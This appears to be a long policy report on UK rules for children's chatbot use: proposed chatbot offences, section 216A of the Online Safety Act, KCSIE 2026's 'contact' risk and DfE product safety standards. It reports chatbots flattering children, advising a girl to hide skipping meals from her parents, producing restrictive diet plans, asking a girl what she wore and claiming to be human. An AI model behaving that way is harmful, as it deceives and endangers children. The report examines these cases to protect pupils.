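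Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) includes the text of one of her offences, which would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced material promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that endangered public safety. Companies would also have committed a crime if they failed to assess those risks, or found one and released the chatbot without trying to reduce it. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, said they would also outlaw coercive design and make senior executives personally liable.

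A ban on coercive design would have taken the law beyond lists of harmful material. The terrorism offence had a weakness, however, because as drafted it made a company guilty if its chatbot produced the prohibited content, with no stated exception for companies that had tested carefully. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so no developer can promise that it will never produce such content. The duties to assess and reduce risks suited the technology better because a careful company could comply with them.

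Kidron first objected to the scope of the government's plan. The new power applied to any internet service capable of generating AI content, which included nearly everything. But officials had told her that they intended to narrow the definition later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover general AI tools or AI search. She also pointed out that the power dealt only with illegal harms and gave families nowhere to complain, since Ofcom has no duty to resolve individual cases. She added that the police had no perpetrator to pursue.

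She also objected to the power it gave to "one person in one department", who could rewrite rules that Parliament had debated for eight years. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who also saw the use of such wide-ranging powers as the problem. The minister replied that the government needed to consult to get the rules right, and that the House could reject them when they came. That safeguard is limited because Parliament can approve or refuse draft regulations of this kind but cannot amend them. Peers who wanted a wider definition of a chatbot would therefore have to vote down the protections on offer.

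The Lords approved the offences Kidron proposed that day, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government still preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. When the bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, the government offered a progress report by the end of the year instead of the offences. Parallel Parliament records that Kidron called this "process not action" and asked the House to insist on her amendments. She lost by 115 votes to 121, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows.

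### Whether the chatbot offence became law

The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April. Two law firms, Clyde & Co (in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*) and Wiggin, have since written that the Act made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

The parliamentary record contradicts the firms' account. The Lords dropped the proposed offence on 16 April, and section 249 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for the progress report that the government had offered instead. The firms may have been describing the bill as it stood in March.

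The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created offences for more specialised tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the second of these offences covers models "optimised" to create such material. An ordinary chatbot that sometimes produces a harmful reply has not been optimised to do so.

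### What section 216A allows

The government's power is now in section 216A of the Online Safety Act. The section came into force on 29 April, but it places no duties on a chatbot company until the Secretary of State makes regulations.

Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the Secretary of State may make regulations amending almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist the serious crimes that the Online Safety Act calls priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, whether or not users can share it. The closed companion could therefore come under the Online Safety Act for the first time, even if its company is based abroad. The regulations could also let Ofcom demand information and impose fines. Kidron told the Lords in April that the regulations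 would not extend to enforcement, but the text as enacted allows them to. Her point about redress was stronger, because a family would still have no right to have Ofcom settle its case.

The restriction to illegal content is more serious. Section 216A covers the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, in sections 9 and 10, but not the duties to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content, in sections 11 and 12. Some of the worst replies would still be illegal, since encouraging someone to take their own life is a crime, but advice on hiding an eating disorder is usually legal. The character site would have to prevent its ballet teacher from giving that advice, while the closed companion could give it without breaking the new rules.

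The Secretary of State has until 31 December 2026 to publish the progress report, unless draft regulations reach Parliament first.

Ministers have another power that does cover legal material. Section 214A of the Online Safety Act, added by *Online safety etc*, a group of provisions also enacted in 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make companies prevent or restrict children's access to particular internet services to protect them from a risk of harm. The government could use it to keep children off a type of companion app. That may be appropriate for some apps, but it wouldn't improve the chatbots themselves, and many children would still use general assistants for their homework.

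### The threat model behind the Act

The Act treats harm as usually starting with another person, who writes a post, uploads an image or publishes a chatbot character, or with a website that a search tool finds. An online service then delivers this content to users in the UK. The company that runs the service is responsible for reducing the risk, and Ofcom checks its work and punishes failures. The Act gives extra protection to users under 18.

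This approach suits the images on X, where someone requests a picture, the network spreads it and the company can remove it. It also suits the chatbots imitating Molly Russell on Character.AI, which users made and staff could delete. It has an advantage over school rules because Ofcom can put pressure on companies that headteachers cannot influence.

A companion app fits less well, because the company's own model writes the replies, which makes the company more like an author than a carrier of other people's material. Section 216A would cover AI-generated content that no user has shared, but an official would still need to find something illegal. In the case of the girl whose chatbot took her side against her friends every night for a month, Ofcom could read the whole conversation and find no illegal messages.

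## Chatbots as a contact risk in school safeguarding guidance

In the 2026 edition of Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE), the Department for Education (DfE) added seven words that put harmful interactions with AI under "contact", a category it had built mainly around harm by other people. If a chatbot takes a girl's side against her friends every night, her school can treat the conversation as a safeguarding concern, even though the chatbot may produce nothing illegal for Ofcom to find.

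### The wording

LGfL's *Online Safety Policy* (2026), a policy template for schools, reproduces the guidance's new definition of contact, which covers "harmful online interaction with other users or generative AI applications that simulate this". The definition in the 2025 edition of the guidance ended at "other users". Mowbray Education compared the two editions paragraph by paragraph and lists the AI phrase as the change to contact in paragraph 163.

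"This" refers to interaction with other users, so on a strict reading the entry covers only software that imitates another person. A companion chatbot with a name and a personality easily fits that description, but a homework assistant isn't presented as another user, even though it converses like one and a child can confide in it. SWGfL reads the entry as covering AI chatbots and companion-style systems. Schools would be sensible to follow that broader reading, because otherwise the category would depend on how a company markets its product.

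The DfE added no examples about AI and kept the old ones: peer pressure, commercial advertising, and adults who pose as children or young adults to groom or exploit them. Teachers therefore have to work out what a harmful interaction with a chatbot looks like. But because the examples include advertising, contact risk already covered more than predatory adults. Only the grooming example involves intention, and the definition doesn't require anyone to mean harm.

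The DfE also added explicit images that pupils make with AI to its conduct category. In those cases the child uses the software as a tool, whereas under contact the software takes the place of the other person.

The contact entry is in Part two of KCSIE, which covers safeguarding management. All staff must read Part one, but those required to read only that part could miss the new phrase. LGfL's template closes this gap in schools that adopt it by making all staff responsible for understanding the four Cs and reporting concerns to the DSL.

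*KCSIE 2026* (Peters, 2026) includes unsafe advice from chatbots among the risks of AI. It advises teachers to consider AI within their existing safeguarding arrangements, so the new wording doesn't give schools a new kind of duty.

### Where the change came from

When the Department for Education consulted on the new edition in February 2026, it did not ask the public about the contact entry. In the section on AI in its *Statutory guidance* (2026), it asked only about two new paragraphs, which would point schools to its policy on generative AI and its online resources for staff. It asked whether people supported these references and whether the addition gave schools enough clarity about ethics, data protection and safeguarding.

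The DfE published the results in July in *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026). Among respondents, 64% supported the references and 5% opposed them. Only 35% thought the addition was clear enough, while 23% disagreed and the rest had no view or thought the question did not apply to them. Some respondents found the wording too general and wanted KCSIE itself to set out what schools should do.

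The DfE raised chatbots near the end of the consultation, where it was collecting evidence on subjects it knew less about. It mentioned growing concern about the "potential misuse" of AI tools, particularly chatbots, and asked whether KCSIE should refer to the emerging risks of AI. Many replies described a problem that can arise without misuse, when a child uses a chatbot as its developer intended. People worried that children might see chatbots as friends or trusted advisers, and that long conversations might affect their wellbeing. Parents and carers raised these concerns most often.

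The DfE reported that an "overwhelming majority" of respondents wanted KCSIE to mention AI risks explicitly, but it gave no percentage. It cautioned that coordinated and incomplete responses may have affected the results for some questions. Several respondents warned that detailed guidance would soon be out of date, and some preferred a link to separate guidance that the department could update more often.

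A short addition to an existing category avoids most of that problem. It may have been one of the "minor changes" the DfE said it made in response to comments, or the department may have planned it before the consultation. The July summary of changes doesn't mention the contact entry, so DSLs can't learn from it which conversations officials had in mind.

### The case for contact

The main argument for classifying chatbots as a contact risk is that harm often develops through the conversation. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) explains how this can happen with extremism. Concern about social media usually focuses on harmful posts or harmful interactions between users. With a chatbot, a user can test ideas and share grievances in private, one to one, over a long period. ISD adds that many chatbots are sycophantic by design and simulate human connection.

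The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) likewise attributes emotional and relational harms to complex interactions between people and machines. However, the harms it describes are correlated with chatbot use, which does not prove that chatbots caused them, and it notes that scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots is limited.

Treating a worrying chatbot conversation as a contact risk puts the pupil on the receiving end, which also leads staff to useful questions, such as how long she has been talking to the chatbot, what she has told it and whether anyone else knows. If staff treated the conversation as content, they would look for a bad message and try to block it, and if they treated it as conduct, they might concentrate on what the pupil had done wrong.

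Grooming follows a pattern that staff can look for. A groomer often begins by winning the child's trust with attention and flattery. He encourages her to keep secrets from people who might object, and she comes to rely on him while seeing less of her family and friends. By the time he asks for a picture or a meeting, she may feel she has nobody to tell.

A chatbot can have similar effects without anyone planning them. It is available at any hour, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with a child who confides in it. If she seems reluctant to talk to her parents, it may support her in keeping quiet. Evenings spent with it also leave her less time for her friends. A teacher who notices that a pupil has become withdrawn and keeps mentioning a friend nobody has met would be right to ask about it, whether the friend is a person or a chatbot.

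ParentsTogether Action (2025), working with another American campaign group, had adult researchers talk to 50 Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children. The researchers logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about 13 an hour, and some harmful patterns emerged within minutes. But they were adults looking for problems, so the rate is weak evidence of how often real children had the same experience. The tests also took place before Character.AI announced its limits on under-18s.

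The comparison with grooming is less useful for predicting what will happen next. A groomer wants something, so a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) who recognises the early steps can anticipate the later ones and intervene. A chatbot's flattery may lead only to more flattery, so a DSL who waits for it to demand a picture may fail to act while the pupil loses touch with her friends. But it would also be a mistake to treat every child who is fond of a chatbot as a grooming victim.

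### The case against, and the missing perpetrator

School procedures for dealing with dangerous adults rely on there being a person to stop. Schools check whether people are barred from working with children. If someone makes an allegation against a member of staff, the headteacher considers whether to refer it to the local authority designated officer (LADO), who oversees such cases.

The DfE made some of these rules stricter in 2026. *Key changes introduced in Keeping Children Safe in Education (KCSIE) 2026* (2026) sets out a new test of more than three days in a 30-day period, so a volunteer who supervises a reading group on four days in a month now needs an enhanced check, including a check of the barred list, even if a teacher is in the room. No equivalent check applies to the chatbots that the same pupils use at home. The DfE's safety standards for AI products in schools do not cover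 what pupils install on their own phones.

Chatbots also differ from groomers in scale. A groomer can message only a limited number of children, and his arrest protects all of them, while a single model may give similar advice to thousands of children in an evening. Each child's school would know about one case at most.

In the March debate on her proposed offences, Baroness Kidron said that when a chatbot entraps a child "there is nowhere to turn", according to Parallel Parliament. The police have no perpetrator to pursue because they do not recognise a chatbot as a person.

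Kidron still used the language of contact, and told peers that the technology "addicts, grooms, abuses and sometimes even kills". One of her examples was a Reddit post which said that Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's voice assistant, had interrupted a girl's story to ask what she was wearing. If a man had asked her that, her parents could have reported him to the police. An anonymous post is weak evidence of how Alexa+ usually behaves, but it shows why chatbots are difficult to treat as a contact risk. The question sounds like grooming, but there may be no person who intended it.

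Kidron's proposed offences would have made the supplier criminally liable. The minister's final remarks included a request for time to consult but did not address whom a family could pursue in the meantime.

A stronger reply is that helping a child does not depend on finding a culprit. Schools already support pupils who self-harm, for example, even though nobody else may be to blame. Kidron exposes a gap in policing and regulation, but schools can still act. In some cases there may also be a perpetrator. Where users can design their own characters, someone could create one to sexualise conversations with children, and a DSL who recorded only that "an AI" was involved might miss that person.

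The American think tank ITIF makes a more general objection in *How Policymakers Should/Shouldn't Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that social media and chatbots are vastly different, and that applying frameworks from one to the other fails to address children's safety. The paper mainly criticises US bills that rely on age verification or vague definitions of harm, so its argument applies only in part to a list that helps teachers notice problems. It does apply to how schools then respond, because their response to contact risks relies heavily on being able to remove a dangerous person.

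### A worked case

Suppose a 13-year-old tells her teacher that she has been skipping meals. She has already told a chatbot, which advised her to keep it from her parents because they would only worry.

A chatbot could plausibly give a child harmful advice. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety platform, summarises tests from 2025 in which researchers gave ChatGPT the stories of fictional teenagers. In the eating-disorder test, ChatGPT produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan after 20 minutes and, five minutes later, gave advice on hiding eating habits from family. OpenAI has released several new models since then, so today's ChatGPT may respond differently.

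**Telling the DSL.** The teacher listens and doesn't promise to keep the matter secret. He doesn't search the girl's phone or try the chatbot himself, because Peters advises staff to report concerns promptly and not to investigate alone. Under LGfL's template, he tells the DSL as soon as possible that day and makes sure the concern is recorded.

A useful record would include the girl's own words, the name of the app, how long she has used it and what else it has advised. If she is willing to show the conversation, the DSL can note exactly what the chatbot wrote. Recording the case as a contact risk could also help other pupils. LGfL's template asks schools to describe the online incidents they have seen over the past year, and a DSL who logs chatbot cases consistently may notice that several pupils in the same year group are using the same companion app.

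**Deciding on a referral.** The DSL now has to consider the girl's health separately from the chatbot's behaviour, because the choice of referral depends almost entirely on her health. The routes are the same as they would be if she had never used a chatbot. If she has missed a few lunches, the school may be able to support her itself, with advice from its local mental health support team. School staff should not diagnose an eating disorder, but they can refer her to a specialist. Targeted early help through Family Help is available if her family consents. If she may be suffering significant harm, the DSL refers her to children's social care.

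In its July response, the Department for Education said it had made clearer the importance of involving parents when a child is distressed, balanced against safeguarding considerations. In this case, the designated safeguarding lead would normally call the girl's parents, which would also counteract the chatbot's advice.

The decision would be different if the girl were hiding that her father hits her, because a call home could put her in danger. The chatbot's advice not to tell her parents might then have been reasonable, provided that it also encouraged her to tell another adult. To judge the chatbot, the DSL therefore needs to know what the girl had told it and whether it suggested anyone else who could help.

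**Reporting the chatbot.** LGfL's template names eight sources of outside support. Five are unlikely to help here because they deal with crime, online sexual abuse, radicalisation, abuse images or harmful sexual behaviour. Of the other three, the local authority can help the girl, and LGfL and a helpline for professionals can advise the DSL. None of the eight can require the developer to change its model.

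The DSL can also report the reply to the company and, if the Online Safety Act covers the service, tell Ofcom.

The table compares these options with what the DSL could do if an adult stranger had given her the same advice in an online game.

| Aim | Adult stranger in a game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Help the girl | School support or a referral | The same |
| Stop the source | The game company can ban him, and the police can investigate if they suspect a crime | Report the reply to the developer, which decides what to do |
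| Protect children he may work with | Tell the LADO if he works with children | No equivalent |
| Warn others about the source | Give his username to the company and the police | Tell Ofcom, if the Act covers the service |

The school's procedure ends once the girl is safe and has support, even though the chatbot may still be giving other children the same advice. If she moves school, the DSL can pass on relevant information under KCSIE's expanded information-sharing guidance. That guidance is about pupils and doesn't give the DSL a way to warn other schools about an app.

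The procedure also depends on the girl doubting the advice enough to mention it. Internet Matters found that two in five children who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, rising to half among vulnerable children. If the girl had agreed that her parents should not know, she would have had little reason to stay behind after the lesson.

### Guidance for other agencies

If the DSL refers the girl to children's social care, the social worker will follow *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, the government's guidance for all agencies that protect children. Juniper Education (2026) lists a March 2026 edition of this guidance among the updates behind the new KCSIE.

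In its February consultation, the Department for Education proposed changing three paragraphs of *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, on early help and schools' work with other agencies, to bring them into line with *Working Together*. The department did not link the AI wording to these changes, so a designated safeguarding lead shouldn't assume that a social worker will understand "contact risk" to include a chatbot. It would be safer for the referral to describe what happened, for example that a girl has confided in a chatbot every night for a month and that it advised her to hide her eating from her parents.

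### The threat model behind contact

Under this classification, the source of harm is an AI application that takes the place of another person and affects the child through conversation. School staff have to notice the problem and tell the DSL, who arranges help with other agencies, while KCSIE gives the developer no role in this process.

School safeguarding guidance has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Online Safety Act. A school has no power over the company, but it can respond to a private conversation on a closed companion app, even if every message is legal and sounds kind. If a teacher learned that a pupil had stopped speaking to her friends, the school could ask what messages the chatbot had been sending her and involve her parents. It could not find out how many other children were receiving similar messages.

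## Chatbots as products that must behave in certain ways

The Department for Education's (DfE) product safety standards for generative AI describe how the software should behave during a worrying conversation. The DfE addresses them to the companies that supply chatbots, which can examine and change how a chatbot answers thousands of pupils, whereas a school can help one pupil at a time. The DfE's safeguarding guidance covers what staff should do after such a conversation.

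### The January 2025 version

The Department for Education published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025 and called its contents "expectations". It was mainly for companies that supply educational technology (edtech) to schools and colleges in England. According to UKAuthority's *Minister announces AI and tech surge for English schools*, technology companies had agreed to the framework, and the department called it the most detailed of its kind in the world.

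The document covered filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. Much of it, such as the rules on passwords and complaints, would suit any school software. The parts about a chatbot's replies mostly concerned harmful material. The product had to block it, tell staff when a pupil looked for it, and explain the block to the pupil in age-appropriate language. The DfE specified outcomes but not methods, so a company could add a separate filter to an existing chatbot.

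Two of the expectations went beyond single messages. Filtering had to stay effective throughout a conversation, and companies had to test new versions before releasing them. But the document did not mention flattery, emotional dependence or the time pupils spend with a chatbot.

### The January 2026 update

On 19 January 2026 the Department for Education (DfE) renamed the expectations "standards" and nearly doubled the number of sections. The site govdiff (2026), which records edits to government web pages, shows that the DfE initially cited changes to the Online Safety Act and emerging risks from generative AI as its reasons. The table compares the 2025 text with the DfE's *Generative AI* (2026).

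| Subject | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Built in or added on top | Built in, as a complete solution |
| Safeguarding alerts | Sent to "local supervisors" | High-risk alerts also go to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) |
| Stated purpose | No section | Suppliers state who the product is for and support their claims with evidence |
| Educational use cases | No section | Suppliers choose the product's intended uses from a list |
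| Cognitive development | No section | Hints before answers |
| Emotional and social development | No section | No human-like self-description, and limits on time |
| Mental health | No section | Detection of distress and a route to human help |
| Manipulation | No section | No sycophancy, deception, unjustified confidence or designs that prolong use |

The 2025 statement that the department did not prescribe methods is gone, and some of the new rules go down to individual phrases.

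**Hints before answers.** Suppose a 12-year-old asks an AI maths tutor to add a half and a third. The tutor should ask what she has tried, or suggest that she find a common denominator. It should then reveal more in stages, and show the full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. It should also record signs that she is letting it think for her, such as pasting in an answer, and report them to her teacher. Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of the exams regulator Ofqual, has since called "outsourcing" student thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential.

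**A product should not present itself as a person.** It should write "this system generates suggestions" rather than "I think", and it should not have a name, avatar or character that could make it seem human. The DfE allows short roleplay for teaching, so a French tutoring product may play a waiter if it clearly frames the scene. The standards forbid products from telling a pupil "You can trust me" or "You shouldn't mention this to anyone else". In the earlier case, the chatbot that advised a 13-year-old to hide from her parents that she was skipping meals would have broken these standards if it had been a school product.

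**Time limits.** The Department for Education (DfE) says the product should suggest breaks and then end the session at a fixed limit that the pupil cannot bypass. It does not say how long a session should be. The pupil can't start again until a teacher or administrator resets the limit, although teachers may override it if they record a reason. A pupil who reaches the limit while revising on a Sunday evening could lose access to her AI tutor until Monday.

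Products should look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, phrases like "no one will help", a surge in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. Depending on how serious the signs are, the product should point the pupil to support or alert the designated safeguarding lead (DSL). The school has to enter the DSL's contact details during setup, and the supplier must confirm them before the product goes live.

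Several of these signs have innocent explanations. A pupil writing about Hamlet will mention suicide, and one with an exam the next morning may refuse to log off.

The section on manipulation covers teachers as well as pupils. It rules out sycophancy, such as "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", along with misleading users, claiming unjustified certainty, and using guilt, fear or peer pressure to motivate them. Products should not try to prolong use for engagement or revenue, or mix advertising with teaching. A school tutor that claimed to be human, as the Character.ai chatbot described earlier did, would clearly fail these requirements.

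### Who advised, and on what evidence

The Department for Education (DfE) summarised the process in its slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026). For the first version, it reviewed research, interviewed experts and held a ministerial roundtable with technology companies. It carried out more interviews and another review in the second half of 2025, and more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools. The slides do not name the experts.

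Bridget Phillipson, the Education Secretary, said that Google and Microsoft had worked on the first version of the standards. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, reports that its chief executive, Jon Chippindall, and chief technology officer, Ian Cunningham, helped the department develop and refine them. It makes sense to consult companies because they know what is technically possible, but they also benefit from rules that their own products can meet.

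The pupil discussions seem to have influenced the result. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) traces the rules on hints to the pupils' idea of a "schools mode". Tim Davies works for Connected by Data, which organised the discussions.

The evidence for the new rules is harder to trace. In her *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said that "experts tell us and research confirms" that human-like AI can lead children to trust it and disclose to it to an unhealthy degree, but she did not name an expert or a study. She also referred to "high profile cases" that had raised the possibility of a link between conversational AI and self-harm. The six new sections of the standards cite no research either. The department's reviews may support every rule, but a supplier who thinks that banning "I think" is excessive has no cited study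 to examine. In the sections on cognitive and emotional development, the DfE describes its rules as a minimum and says that it may change them as more evidence emerges.

### Who must meet the standards

The standards cover generative AI products that companies deploy, market or make accessible for use in education. They could therefore cover a general assistant if a school gives its pupils accounts, but would not cover a pupil's use of it through a personal account at home.

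Many edtech companies build their products on a language model that they rent from a larger developer. The DfE accepts that some standards have to be met "further up the supply chain" but makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring that they are. That gives the school one company to hold to account. But the supplier usually can't retrain the model. It can write instructions for the model, check its replies before pupils see them, or switch to another developer. Davies points out that companies often start with models tuned towards sycophancy and fast answers, so following the standards can mean "swimming against the tide".

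No law requires suppliers to comply with the standards as a whole. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, describes them as "non-statutory", and the edtech company Avallain read the 2025 version the same way in *UK’s Generative AI*. However, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, the department told Parliament that the standards set out safeguards that developers "must meet".

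Some of the standards repeat legal duties. The sections on privacy and testing, for example, list laws that meeting the standards could help a company comply with, including data protection law and the Equality Act 2010. The six sections added in 2026 have no such lists. If an AI tutor misuses pupils' data, the Information Commissioner can act against whoever is responsible. A school whose AI tutor flatters pupils can complain or stop paying, but the standards do not identify a law that the supplier has broken.

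Product safety law might help in serious cases. In its section on testing, the DfE cites the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The government has proposed a new framework to update these rules, according to Consumer Scotland's *Response to consultation on the UK’s new product safety framework*.

### How a supplier could show that a product is not sycophantic

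Some of the standards are easy to check and others would need months of research.

| Rule | Possible check | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| The school must enter the DSL's details | Try to activate the product without them | Very little |
| No "I think" | Search a large sample of replies | Which roleplay is justified |
| A hard time limit | Try to get round it | How long a session should be |
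| Full solutions only after a genuine attempt | Submit blank, copied and nonsense attempts | What counts as genuine |
| No sycophancy | Compare replies to right and wrong pupils over many trials | What failure rate is acceptable |
| No emotional dependence | Follow pupils' use and wellbeing over months | Whether the product caused any change |

The DfE gives an example of sycophancy but no test for it. A supplier could search for phrases like "brilliant idea", but this would miss a tutor that politely accepts wrong answers, and it would penalise one that praises good work. Sycophancy depends on whether the praise or agreement is deserved, so a tester has to know the right answer.

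A supplier could test a maths tutor with pairs of conversations. In the first, a pupil says that three quarters of 20 is 12 and, when corrected, insists that his teacher told him so. In the second, a pupil gives the correct answer, 15, and then starts to doubt it. A good tutor would stick to 15 in both. The second conversation is necessary because a tutor that contradicted everyone would pass the first. For essays, the supplier could submit the same essay twice, once with a note that the pupil is very proud of it, and compare the feedback.

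Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the supplier would have to repeat each test. If it found no failures in 300 independent trials, a common statistical rule of thumb would put the upper limit of the true failure rate at about 1% (three divided by the number of trials). If pupils had 50,000 similar exchanges a week, up to 500 could still go wrong. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble what pupils type, and testing with short maths questions would provide little evidence about how the model handles an evening-long conversation about a quarrel.

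The standards call for "sufficient" testing with realistic users but do not specify a number of trials, a length of conversation or a pass mark, and they don't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. Nine days after the update, Teachmate published a table setting out how it met each standard. Third Space Learning, which sells tutoring to schools, did something similar for Skye, its spoken AI maths tutor, in *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*. The DfE tells developers to avoid names that could give an impression of personhood, and a company should not decide for itself whether "Skye" does so.

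There is some evidence that self-assessment in this market is unreliable. Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute, which audits educational software, checked whether ten widely used platforms worked as their companies' documents claimed. It reported to the Commons Education Committee that companies usually showed compliance through policies and seldom through controls that an auditor could verify, and that rules for the platforms' AI features were often underdeveloped or missing. The audits came before the 2026 standards and covered a small, anonymous sample, and the institute has an interest in recommending more audits. But the finding is consistent with *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a scoping report on trialling such products, which says the industry has struggled to produce good evidence of how well they work.

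### When the underlying model changes

Both versions of the standards require suppliers to test new versions or models of a product before release. This works well when the supplier controls the release. But a supplier that rents its model may learn of an update only after the developer has made it, so a tutor that a school approved in September can behave differently in November with the same name, price and appearance.

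The DfE refers to new versions "of the product", so a supplier could argue that changing the underlying model does not count as releasing one. It is more sensible to treat a new model as a new version, because the rules on sycophancy and confidence concern tendencies that come largely from the model's training. Test results for one model are therefore weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

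A careful supplier could ask the developer for a fixed version of the model, run a standard set of test conversations whenever the model or its instructions changed, and hold back the update if the results got worse. It could not delay forever, because developers eventually withdraw old models. The supplier would also need to tell schools about the change, which the standards do not clearly require. Under the standards, suppliers should announce changes in a product's intended uses, but this may not cover a tutor that has become more flattering and is still used for the same purpose.

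### Monitoring disclosures and protecting privacy

Under the standards, a school chatbot should alert an adult who has a duty to act if a pupil tells it that she has stopped eating. Companion apps have no such link to her school. But to provide one, the school chatbot has to examine what every pupil types.

The Department for Education says products should record prompts and replies, measure how long each pupil uses them, and detect when pupils write about their feelings or families. They should also summarise the level and nature of every learner's engagement, including learners who give no cause for concern. Under the same section, suppliers should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, limit access to authorised staff, and use the data for nothing else. The more a product has to monitor, the more data this minimum includes, so the rule protects privacy less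 than it appears to.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy tells his AI maths tutor that his parents are separating and he can't concentrate. He isn't in danger, and he may not want his teacher to know. The standards offer him some protection, since reports to teachers should describe the level of personal engagement without directly disclosing what he wrote. But a teacher who reads that he has been unusually personal with the software will probably wonder why, and may ask him about it in front of his friends.

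If the boy discovers that staff receive such reports, he may take his worries to a companion app on his phone, where no adult will see them. Monitoring could then make the school's figures look better while moving the riskiest conversations to where staff can't monitor them. If the product didn't tell him about the monitoring, it would mislead him and ignore the Information Commissioner's code on children's data. The DfE cites that code's rule that companies should tell children clearly when they are being monitored.

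False alarms also take up the DSL's time. In a school of 1,000 pupils who each have three sessions a week, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of sessions would produce 30 false alarms a week. The DSL might start to skim the alerts and miss one about a girl who has stopped eating. Under the standards, high-risk alerts should reach the DSL "within an agreed timescale", but there is no target for accuracy.

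Privacy specialists began working on the wider problem before these standards existed. *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work at the Digital Futures Commission?* (Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong) sets out ten criteria for certifying educational technology, the first of which is full compliance with the Information Commissioner's code. The criteria cover safeguarding tools as well as teaching tools, so a company could not excuse excessive data collection by saying that it protects children. The EDDS Institute found that the platforms it audited did not consistently show that they collected only the data they needed. It also warned that software that records and interprets children's behaviour may affect how schools see them.

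Schools can reduce the conflict without abandoning either aim. The DSL could receive a pupil's exact words when there is a specific sign of danger, while teachers see only information about learning. The supplier could delete ordinary conversations after a short, published period. Pupils should have all this explained in words they understand before they start. The boy would keep most of his privacy under these rules, and the girl's message would still reach an adult. The standards leave suppliers and schools to decide how serious a sign must be before an alert goes out.

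### Avoiding personal conversation and responding to distress

Under the standards, products should not discuss personal or emotionally sensitive subjects with pupils, but should recognise distress and respond supportively. A product can follow both rules by answering briefly and referring the pupil to a person, but a badly designed one could apply the first rule by ignoring a distressed pupil.

A girl working on fractions might type, "I'm useless and no one will help." An AI tutor that replies "Let's get back to the question" avoids personal conversation but fails her, while one that spends an hour asking about her childhood acts as a counsellor, which the DfE wants to prevent. A better reply might be, "That sounds really hard, and you deserve help from someone who can listen properly. Is there a teacher nearby you could talk to?" The tutor could add that the school's safeguarding lead will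 get a message.

The DfE wants language that is "non-validating", which probably means that the software should not confirm a pupil's belief that she is useless or that nobody cares. But counsellors often use "validating" to mean acknowledging a person's feelings, so a developer who took the word literally might remove "That sounds really hard" from this reply. The ban on "I" also pushes developers towards wording that could sound cold to a pupil in distress.

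Choosing the right person for the girl to tell is also difficult. The standards list teachers, family, peers and crisis services as possible sources of help. Her parents may not be safe to tell, and the software may have no information about her home, so it would be safer for it to suggest several people and let the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) decide whether to call her parents.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of AI toys for the early years. The researchers warned that toys which misread emotions may leave a child without comfort from the toy or from an adult. A teenager using a school's AI tutor is in a different position, especially if the alert works. If the alert fails, the tutor will only have changed the subject when she said she needed help.

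### Responses and the certification scheme

Suppliers have mostly welcomed the standards in public. Third Space Learning calls them the first shared benchmark for AI tools in schools, and the law firm Stone King also approved of the update in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*. Davies supports the new rules but suspects that many tools already in schools do not meet them. He reports that pupils want proof that a product is safe before they have to use it, and a say in that decision.

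Educators have been more cautious about the products themselves. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that a professional body for tutors feared the tools in the government's planned AI tutoring programme would lack human oversight, and asked ministers to consult its members first. The standards partly address this concern by requiring products to send alerts and reports to staff, but alerts are useful only if staff have time to read them. The UK Safer Internet Centre argues that schools need "more help and support, not just more expectations", in a statement republished in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* (Powell).

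The DfE plans to address doubts about enforcement with a certification scheme. The plan became public in October 2026, after a government-funded pilot found that schools persistently struggled to tell which products would meet their needs (Kenney, 2026, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*). In early November, the education minister Paul Waugh spoke of a "Wild West" in edtech and of platforms that use game-like features to increase screen time (Tes, 2026, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*).

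The consultation opened on 10 November. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the DfE would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Products would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to the consultation, as quoted in *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026).

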